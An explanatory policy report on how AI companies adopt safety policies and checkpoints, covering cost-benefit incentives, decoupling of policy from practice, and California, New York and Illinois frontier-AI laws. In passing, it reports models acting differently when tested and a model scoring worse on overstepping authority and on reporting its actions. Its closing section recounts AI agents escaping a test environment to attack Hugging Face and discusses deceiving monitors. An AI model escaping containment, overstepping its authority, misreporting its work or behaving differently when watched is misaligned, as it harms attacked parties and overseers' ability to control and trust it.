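# How companies come to adopt internal AI safety policies and checkpoints: the pressures on them and the evidence of what they do

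## What an internal AI safety policy is, and who presses companies to have one

An internal AI safety policy is a company's written rules on which AI risks it looks for, who reviews them and what must happen before anyone uses or releases an AI system. The rules may cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or everyday matters, such as whether a recruiter may let software reject job applicants. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, piloted the first policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023. Other AI companies followed voluntarily, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Since then, a few governments have begun to write parts of these policies into law, and boards, investors, insurers and customers also ask companies about AI risk.

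A checkpoint is the part of a policy that can delay an AI system. The system may not go further until a named person or body has reviewed defined evidence and approved it. A meeting where colleagues discuss a new model is not a checkpoint if the launch goes ahead whatever they conclude, and neither is a test whose result nobody has to read.

Two kinds of company write such policies: developers, which build AI models or systems, and deployers, which use them in their own business or products. A company can be both. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks American state legislation, lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of developers, and businesses that use AI tools to interact with customers as an example of deployers. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for roughly what "developer" means here. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a company is also a provider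 if it has someone else build a system and then puts it into service under its own name. A shop that commissions a chatbot and launches it as its own is therefore both a provider and a deployer.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Each law sets its own thresholds for who qualifies. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law archived in AGORA, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A frontier developer's published policy on severe risks is usually called a frontier safety framework.

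### One release, step by step

Frontier AI developers differ in the details of how they manage risk, but the leading risk-management standards typically share four activities: identifying risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process. This list comes from the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

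Companies start by listing what could go wrong. Staff trace how a model's capabilities might lead to serious harm, which security engineers call threat modelling. Google's account of its practices for the OECD describes a "risk map" that helps staff see which risks matter most for a given launch. Most frontier developers concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act with a high degree of autonomy.

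Companies then test the model. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to make the model misbehave. Staff compare the results with the company's capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. This comparison takes judgement. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low. Even after testing, a company may be unable to rule out a danger.

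The developer then adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, vet customers before giving them access, or guard the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) against theft. Staff often test again with the safeguards switched on. They then write up the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house specialists draft a risk report, colleagues look for flaws in it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and which plans may go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic publishes these reports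 every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.

The developer can release the model in stages, starting with a small group of users, or through an online service it controls. Afterwards, staff monitor how people use the model and close the accounts of those who abuse it. When something goes badly wrong, they write an incident report, and in the most serious cases SB 53 requires the developer to report to the state within 15 days. Staff add what they learn to the list of risks for the next model.

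A company can also place a checkpoint well before release, because its own staff use a model, and may use it to build the next one, before customers see it. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The wait is a checkpoint only if somebody has to review evidence during those 14 days and approve the next step.

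### The shorter version at a deployer

Most companies that use AI do not train models, and their review is much simpler. For example, if a retailer wanted to buy software to rank job applicants, someone on its compliance team would first enter the tool in an inventory of the AI systems the company uses, along with its purpose, the data it handles and the manager responsible for it.

The retailer then asks the vendor what data it used to train the tool and whether it has checked if the tool ranks equally qualified women or older applicants lower. It also asks who can see the applicants' files and whether the vendor will tell it when the underlying model changes. The compliance team uses the answers to give the tool a risk rating. The team rates software that affects who gets a job as high risk, and a customer-service chatbot that only gives opening hours as low risk. A chatbot that can promise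 refunds gets a higher rating.

Finally, the head of personnel and a company lawyer approve the purchase, perhaps on condition that a recruiter reads every rejected application for the first three months. This sign-off is a checkpoint only if the purchasing department cannot pay the vendor without both signatures. Unlike the developer, the retailer usually cannot examine the model, so the quality of its review depends on the vendor's answers.

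### How a company learns of a risk

A review can deal only with risks that somebody has noticed. A developer learns of risks most directly from its own tests. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that OpenAI's new model GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one on the limits of its authority and the other on how it reported its actions during a task. Staff can also raise concerns without waiting for a scheduled test. Anthropic's employees may report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and can choose to report to someone who does not answer to the officer in charge of that policy.

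Other warnings come from outside the company. A government institute that tests a model may find a weakness and tell the developer. Regulators publish guidance on the failures they expect firms to look for. A company can also learn of a problem from an incident report by another company that uses the same model, although Bengio and colleagues found that developers, deployers and the firms that host models share limited information with one another.

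A deployer like the retailer runs few tests, and may first be asked about its use of AI on a form, when an insurer wants to know which AI tools it uses before renewing its cover, or a large customer asks before signing a contract. Lawsuits come after the harm, and companies can be slow to learn from them because it is hard to trace an injury to a particular design choice when the model's developer, the builder of the application, the deployer and the user all contributed to it.

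Many of these warnings come from people or organizations with leverage over the company. Governments pass laws, issue guidance, test models and negotiate voluntary commitments, such as the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Industry bodies write the technical standards and codes of practice that companies copy and auditors check them against. The remaining group is commercial and corporate-governance actors: directors, who can question or replace management, and investors, insurers, customers and private parties who sue the company.

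### Five levels of adoption

Any of them may ask whether a company has "adopted" AI safety measures, and a truthful yes can mean very different things. Adoption can be divided into five levels, each with its own kind of proof.

1. A public statement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The signed promise is the proof.
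2. A written policy. Here the proof is the document. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which left eight of the Seoul signatories with a promise and no published policy. Nine of the twelve had stated conditions for halting a deployment.
3. A checkpoint with a named decision-maker. The chipmaker NVIDIA scores the risk of its models from 1 to 5. At 4 the leader of the business unit must approve a detailed risk assessment, and at 5 an independent committee must, as Bengio and colleagues summarise its framework.
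4. A record that the company ran the checkpoint. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its determination that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, together with a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage.
5. A record that the checkpoint changed, delayed or stopped something. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns, and its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported.

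Records at level 4 vary in what outsiders can learn from them, and when. In its Claude determination, Anthropic admitted that ruling out the threshold had required more subjective judgement than it would like. In 2024 it also disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google may well have had an internal record on the day of release, but the public could not have checked it.

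Level 5 covers changes that cause no delay. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. The companies still released the models, but with protections they might otherwise have left out.

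Policies and delayed releases must be counted separately. Suppose 90 of 100 firms have a written policy, and two of those 90 held something back last year because of a review. Adoption at level 2 is then 90 per cent, but this doesn't show that 90 firms would stop a dangerous product. The two delays are evidence about two decisions and reveal little about the other 88 policies. Some of those 88 firms may have checkpoints that work so well that engineers fix problems before the review, while at others the reviewers may approve whatever reaches them. The two kinds of firm look alike from outside, and Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether frontier developers comply with their own frameworks, and no standardised audits.

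Even a real delay may not count as level 5. Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 that it would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident had prompted the decision. The delay is costly and goes well beyond a statement, but it postpones training rather than holding back a finished model, and we can't tell from the announcement alone whether a checkpoint in the company's policy led to it. The OpenAI case comes closer, because researchers raised concerns about a particular model before the company decided to hold it back. However, Beaumont reported that the company delayed the release, while Kanchwala reported that it cancelled it.

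## Why a company would adopt a safety checkpoint, and why it might adopt one only on paper

Holding back a finished model, as OpenAI did in September 2026, costs a company sales and gives its competitors time to catch up. Economists would expect a company to do this only if skipping a safety review would cost it more. Sociologists who study organizations add that a company can gain a good deal from having a safety policy even if nobody follows it. The two accounts lead to different expectations about how a company will respond when a government, an insurer or a customer asks for a checkpoint.

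### The company's calculation

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system and must decide whether to make the release wait for a real checkpoint, with a reviewer who can refuse. On purely financial grounds, it should run the checkpoint if

e·q·L + p·F > C + D

The left side is what the company saves. In it, q is the chance that the unreviewed system causes a serious failure, e is the share of such failures that the checkpoint prevents, and L is the loss the company itself would bear, mostly in compensation and repairs. The left side also includes p, the chance that someone punishes the company for skipping the checkpoint, and F, the fine. On the right side, C is the cost of running the checkpoint and D is the cost of the delay.

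In an invented example, q is 1%, e is one half and L is $2 billion, so the checkpoint saves the company $10 million in expected losses. If p is 0.2 and F is $1 million, avoiding the fine is worth another $0.2 million. The checkpoint costs $2 million to run, and the delay costs $40 million. The company would spend $42 million to save $10.2 million, so it skips the checkpoint.

Now suppose that the failure would cost society $10 billion, including the company's $2 billion. The checkpoint would then prevent $50 million of expected harm, which is more than its full cost. The company would still skip it, because it counts only its own fifth of the harm. Such gaps between a company's losses and society's are common where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without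 consent, for example, the victim bears much of the harm.

Three changes would each be enough to reverse the decision:

| Change to the example | Company saves | Company spends | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.2 million | $42 million | Skip |
| Fine rises from $1 million to $161 million | $42.2 million | $42 million | Run |
| Company's own loss from a failure rises from $2 billion to $8.4 billion | $42.2 million | $42 million | Run |
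| Rivals must wait too, so delay costs only $5 million | $10.2 million | $7 million | Run |

The break-even fine is $160 million. Better detection can't replace a larger fine here, because even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would add only $1 million to the left side. In a model of the AI supply chain, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines raise spending on safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but the government has to pay for them.

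A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so a developer worth $500 million can lose at most $500 million to liability, however much damage it does. A rule that delays every competitor equally does not depend on a huge fine or lawsuit.

The calculation can be much easier for a deployer. Suppose the retailer that wants software to rank job applicants faces a 2% chance of a discrimination claim that would cost it $5 million. A review that halves that chance saves $50,000 on average. If the review costs $20,000 and waiting two weeks for the software costs another $10,000, the retailer should run the review even if no law requires it.

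The inequality leaves out the company's reputation, which a failure can damage for years, and the reactions of its staff. Researchers may leave a company they consider reckless, and engineers may resent one that keeps blocking their launches. The inequality also requires a value for q, which is never known for a new model. If staff in the first example think q could be anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, the expected saving from preventing failures runs from $1 million to $50 million, and the right decision changes within that range. The tests that would narrow the range are usually part of the checkpoint, so a company that skips the checkpoint may never learn whether it should have run it.

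It is also unclear how much of D is a loss to society. If customers buy from a rival during the delay, most of the company's $40 million goes to the rival, and the checkpoint costs society little more than the $2 million it takes to run. If the system would have helped doctors detect cancer, patients also lose that benefit during the delay. And if the rival's product is more dangerous, the delay may only move the risk elsewhere.

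### Competition and the cost of delay

In the first example D is by far the largest cost, and competition is the main reason to expect it to be large. A company that delays a model for more tests may lose market share to less cautious competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: a developer prefers profits now to profits later, would bear only part of the harm from a disaster it risks causing, and wants to beat its rivals. It also reviews earlier models of AI competition. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed in 2026 that an industry split among more companies puts more of its resources into speed.

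The pressure may be strongest on companies that are falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simplified two-player race and found that falling behind led players to make less safe choices. A laboratory game is very different from a real company's decision, but the result suggests that D can rise sharply for a company whose rival has just released a better model.

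Anthropic cited competition when it dropped a safety pledge in February 2026. Its original policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

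This argument makes a financial claim, that D is too high for one company to bear, and a safety claim, that a lone pause prevents little harm because a rival's model could cause the same disaster. If the safety claim is right, e is small for the worst risks even when the company's own review is excellent. Both claims suit a company that would rather not pause, and outsiders will find them hard to test. Anthropic's later decision to postpone training its next model shows that competition does not rule out every unilateral delay. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without action by regulators. A rule that binds all AI companies would help by lowering D for each.

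Competition doesn't always work against safety, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) of two firms that face a common risk of disaster. In their model, racing can continue indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Slowing down together is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their capabilities from each other.

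Business customers can also push developers towards safety. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, firms that build products on a developer's AI bear some of the cost when it fails, so they want it to be safer. Competition among these firms generally raises investment in safety. The model assumes that the firms are all alike, which real customers are not. Given this pressure from customers, the race argument is most convincing for developers that compete to be first with a new capability, and weaker for a company that sells an established product to demanding buyers.

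### Requiring companies to plan

If a government finds companies' own incentives too weak, it could prescribe safety measures itself, but it would need to know which ones work. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three approaches. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or procedures. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a maximum level of pollution, and let firms decide how to reach it. Management-based regulation requires firms to plan and document risk controls of their own choosing.

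Prescribed procedures work best when firms are similar and their technology is stable, because one set of instructions fits every firm. Rules about results work when the regulator can measure the results cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan for their own risks, is most justified when firms differ widely and results are hard to measure. A firm then knows far more than an inspector about what could go wrong in its own operations, and a duty to plan makes it use that knowledge. The duty may also lead the firm to look for risks it would otherwise find too expensive to study.

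AI seems to meet both conditions. Hiring software, a shop's chatbot and a frontier model have little in common, and The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* bases its case for management-based regulation on this extreme variety. A regulator also can't wait for a rare catastrophe to measure how likely it is. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, consider fixed barriers unrealistic for AI and prefer flexible "leashes", but they accept that these also need human oversight to protect people.

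The kind of oversight matters, because writing a plan and following it are separate decisions. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm compares the expected penalty for having no plan, the expected penalty for having one and ignoring it, the cost of planning, and the gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The AI company in the first example would lose $32 million by running its checkpoint, before any penalties, because it would spend $42 million to prevent $10 million of its own losses. Suppose that writing a policy costs $0.3 million, that having none brings an expected penalty of $1 million, and that ignoring one brings an expected penalty of $0.2 million. The company then has these options:

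- It writes nothing and expects to lose $1 million.
- It writes a policy, ignores it and expects to lose $0.5 million.
- It writes a policy, follows it and expects to lose $32.3 million.

The cheapest choice is paper compliance: having the required policy without letting it affect decisions. Raising the penalty for having no policy would not help, since the company already has one. The regulator has to raise the expected penalty for ignoring the policy above $32 million. If the chance of punishment is 0.2, the fine must again be more than $160 million.

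Requiring firms to plan is sometimes enough to get them to act. Massachusetts required firms that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less, but did not require them to carry out their plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported making at least some of the changes they had identified, presumably because many of the changes saved money. Coglianese and Lazer think firms more often have no good reason either to plan or to act, so the regulator must enforce both. Requiring firms only to carry out whatever they plan can backfire, because it gives them a reason to plan less or to hide what they find. By the same logic, an AI developer that must obey its own policy has a reason to leave out any promise to halt.

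Food regulation shows how hard enforcement can be. In the 1990s the United States began to require meat, poultry and fish processors to identify "critical control points", the steps at which they could remove or reduce a hazard, and to set a limit for each one. Inspectors visited fish processors only once a year, and in about half of the visits the production line they came to inspect was not running, so they could check only the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that broke it. In-depth reviews of 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations in 44 of them, usually because the plant had not analysed its hazards completely.

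Even so, salmonella in the meat that the government sampled fell by between about 10% and 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such before-and-after figures do not rule out other causes. But the figures suggest that a management-based rule can achieve something even when some firms do not fully comply.

### How a policy comes apart from practice

The company in the calculation above knows it is pretending, but Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain how the same gap between policy and practice can open without anyone planning to deceive. They argue that organizations often adopt parts of their formal structure (departments, job titles, policies and procedures) because society regards them as proper, not because they make the work go better. A company without a safety department looks negligent to courts, insurers and its own employees.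 Similarly, No Smoking signs protect an organization from looking negligent whether or not anyone enforces them.

Following every such rule would get in the way of daily work, so the organization keeps its formal rules separate from the work itself, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave decisions to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting figures on results. People assume that others are acting in good faith, and inspections become ceremonial because a serious one might show otherwise. Outsiders often cooperate, since accepting a certificate is easier than checking the work behind it. An AI company could end up doing this without meaning to deceive anyone if it appointed a respected review board, sent it a summary of each launch and never asked how often the board had changed anything.

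The law can widen the gap between a company's policy and its practice by leaving central terms undefined. The sociologist Lauren Edelman made this argument about American civil rights law in a 1992 article, which Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises. The law banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. Edelman suggested that many created structures that symbolised their commitment instead of making substantive changes. A legal duty to take "reasonable" care with AI would leave companies similar room to interpret what the law requires.

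Courts may also reward a company for a policy that exists only on paper. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec writes that American law in several fields reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that it has an "effective" compliance structure, but she finds little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct. The AI company in the first example expects to lose $20 million from failures if it skips the checkpoint. If a written policy persuaded judges to cut its liability by a tenth, the policy would save the company $2 million even if it prevented no failures.

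A company can also follow its policy and still prevent very little. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argue that organizations face growing pressure to do what their policies require, and that scholars should therefore study the gap between practice and results as well as the gap between policy and practice. For example, if a reviewer reads every report before every launch but relies on tests that miss the danger, the checkpoint is real but its e is close to zero.

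### How a symbol can gain force

Some scholars reply that a policy adopted for show can later change what a company does, because somebody has to run it. *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, by Kelly and Dobbin, describes how federal enforcement of equal-opportunity law in the 1970s led American employers to hire specialists. When the Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, the specialists defended their programmes and recast them as diversity management. Dobbin similarly found, in *Strength of a Weak State*, that after companies created offices in response to federal policy, managers soon described those offices as cost-effective solutions to business problems.

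The programmes' survival doesn't prove that they helped anyone. In a study of more than a hundred organizations, Konrad and colleagues found that personnel practices which explicitly took account of race or sex were associated with some better outcomes for women and people of colour. They concluded that the practices had helped, even though employers may have adopted them as symbols. But employers that already treated these groups better may have been more willing to adopt the practices, so the association is only moderate evidence that the practices caused the better outcomes.

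Symbolic AI policies have also gained force through legislation. GovAI notes that the voluntary frontier safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a company can still drop the commitments that constrain it, as Anthropic did when it gave up its promise to pause, which might have cost it a great deal, while keeping the inexpensive role of Responsible Scaling Officer.

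### What each account predicts

Both accounts predict many written policies wherever the law or public opinion demands them, so counting policies cannot show which account is right. They differ on where real checkpoints will appear. If companies decide by weighing costs, reviewers will have the most power where a delay would hurt the company little or where the company would bear most of the harm from a failure, and the least when a rival is about to release a competing model. If companies are seeking legitimacy, policies should appear first at those that governments watch most closely, as compliance offices did in Dobbin's study, even if other companies run greater risks. Meyer and Rowan would also expect companies in the same industry to have similar documents but very different practices.

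The accounts differ more sharply about inspection. If the economic account is right, a higher expected penalty for ignoring a policy should change release decisions, and a company with a working checkpoint should welcome an inspector who can prove to customers that it works. Meyer and Rowan predict that organizations will try to minimize inspection, and that outside bodies will often let them.

The accounts also differ on what happens when the pressure stops. A company that runs a checkpoint only to avoid a fine should drop it soon after the government stops enforcing the rule. But if Kelly and Dobbin's history is a guide, the people hired to run the checkpoint will find new reasons for the company to keep it.

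## What the law requires companies to do internally

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to write a safety policy, publish it and follow it. All three laws are management-based regulation, since they leave most of the policy's contents to the developer. European Union law places similar duties on the same companies and comes closer to requiring a real checkpoint. Companies that only use AI have fewer legal duties to review it, and the EU has postponed the main ones.

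### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, puts those recommendations into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

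The law's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations includes those used for later fine-tuning and other changes, according to the text archived in AGORA, so a developer can cross it by continuing to train an older model. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including that of affiliated companies.

SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

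- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law therefore does not cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants, however much harm it does. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

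A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten matters. These include how it sets capability thresholds and tests models against them, which safeguards it applies based on the results, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also cover how the developer manages risks from models that its own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

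SB 53 comes closest to requiring a checkpoint when it requires a company to describe how it reviews test results and safeguards before deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The law does not specify who should make that decision or what result should lead to a refusal. A company could comply with a written policy, level 2 of the five levels of adoption, and never appoint anyone who can stop a release. But the law also requires a company to follow its own framework, so if the framework states that a safety officer must approve every release, releasing a model without that approval is illegal.

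SB 53 requires a company to review its framework every year. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission. For example, if a developer dropped a promise to pause training under certain conditions, as Anthropic dropped a similar pledge from its policy in February 2026, the law would require it to explain the change but not to keep the promise.

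**Reports at release.** Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report covers facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. A large developer that published this information weeks after a release, as Google did with its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be breaking the law.

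The duty to publish begins when a developer makes a model available to others. For models that only its own staff use, a large developer must send summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks, although the law excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time. Companies may black out trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

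A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Individual reports stay confidential, and from January 2027 the office will produce an annual summary that doesn't name companies.

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, and only the attorney general can sue for the money. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the section on fines does not mention them. Fines for several violations would probably still total far less than the $160 million break-even fine in the earlier example. The fines alone are therefore unlikely to persuade a company to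 accept an expensive delay, though the publicity from a lawsuit may matter more.

### Protection for employees who report a danger

The state relies heavily on what companies disclose, so it needs employees who will report a false disclosure. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law, or retaliate against them for doing so. The same protection applies if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause for their belief, even if it turns out to be wrong.

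Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out anyone the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to an action against them, such as dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The court can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

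These protections leave out many of the people who might notice a problem. A product engineer who sees a model behave dangerously is not a covered employee unless managing such risks is part of the job. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer who reports a breach of SB 53. But a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law, and an engineer who reports that kind of danger has weaker legal protection.

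### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk, frontier model and large frontier developer. The original bill was harsher, allowing fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. Lawmakers then negotiated changes with the governor, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the replacement text. Illinois followed with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

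| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
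| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so a company gains little by delaying its own decision about whether an incident occurred.

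New York assigns supervision to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts for officials, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can also write new rules, for example to require more information after an incident. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. New York's ability to add requirements without new legislation may matter more than its higher fines.

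The New York text has no whistleblower section, although the state's general labour law already protects employees who report dangers to public health or safety. Illinois copies most of California's protections, including the narrow definition of a covered employee.

The most important difference is that Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying. The audit report must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework.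 The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Audits could reveal that a company isn't following its framework, which the published framework alone cannot show. An auditor who finds that a company released three models without the approvals its framework required would have to report it. However, *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the audits test companies against their own standards. A company that follows a weak framework could therefore receive a clean report.

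### The federal challenge to state laws

The three state laws are so similar that lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), call them a "de facto national compliance standard". Another legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, stresses the differences, such as New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, and describes the act as one more state standard at odds with federal policy. But the laws share most of their wording, and a developer could meet all three deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours, so the differences add little to the cost of compliance.

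The Trump administration wants one federal approach in place of separate state laws. An executive order sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, and IAPP describes the RAISE Act as the first major state AI law to pass despite the order. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and overriding one generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation from an agency that Congress has given that power.

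The Federal Communications Commission raised the second possibility in September 2025, when it asked for comments on whether it could override state AI laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined 23 others in opposing the idea, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

Supporters of a single federal law argue that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules for one model. The states reply that their residents would lose protections that no federal law replaces. The state laws leave room for compromise, because each lets a developer report incidents under a federal rule instead if the state finds that rule at least as strict. Illinois also requires that the federal rule mandate independent audits.

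### Did the attack on Hugging Face count as an incident?

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Many people who called for frontier AI laws had this kind of event in mind. But California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

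The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

| Type of incident | Are death or injury necessary? | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them | Yes | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No, if property damage is large enough | The conduct fits, but the scale probably does not |
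| The developer loses control of a model | Yes | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No | Arguable |

For the second type, an autonomous cyberattack and a model that evades its developer's control are both on the list of catastrophic conduct, but a catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. SB 53 does not settle whether the actual harm has to reach that threshold. The more natural reading is that it does, and an attack on one hosting platform would rarely be large enough. A lawyer could still argue that a catastrophic risk came about in part, because agents that escaped in the same way might have done far more damage.

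That leaves deception, the only type that requires neither injury nor major damage. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that exploit a flaw in their test environment have bypassed a control, but they may not have deceived anyone. The case for a report would be much stronger if they had also hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitors. The exclusion for tests would not apply if the test was meant to measure something other than deception.

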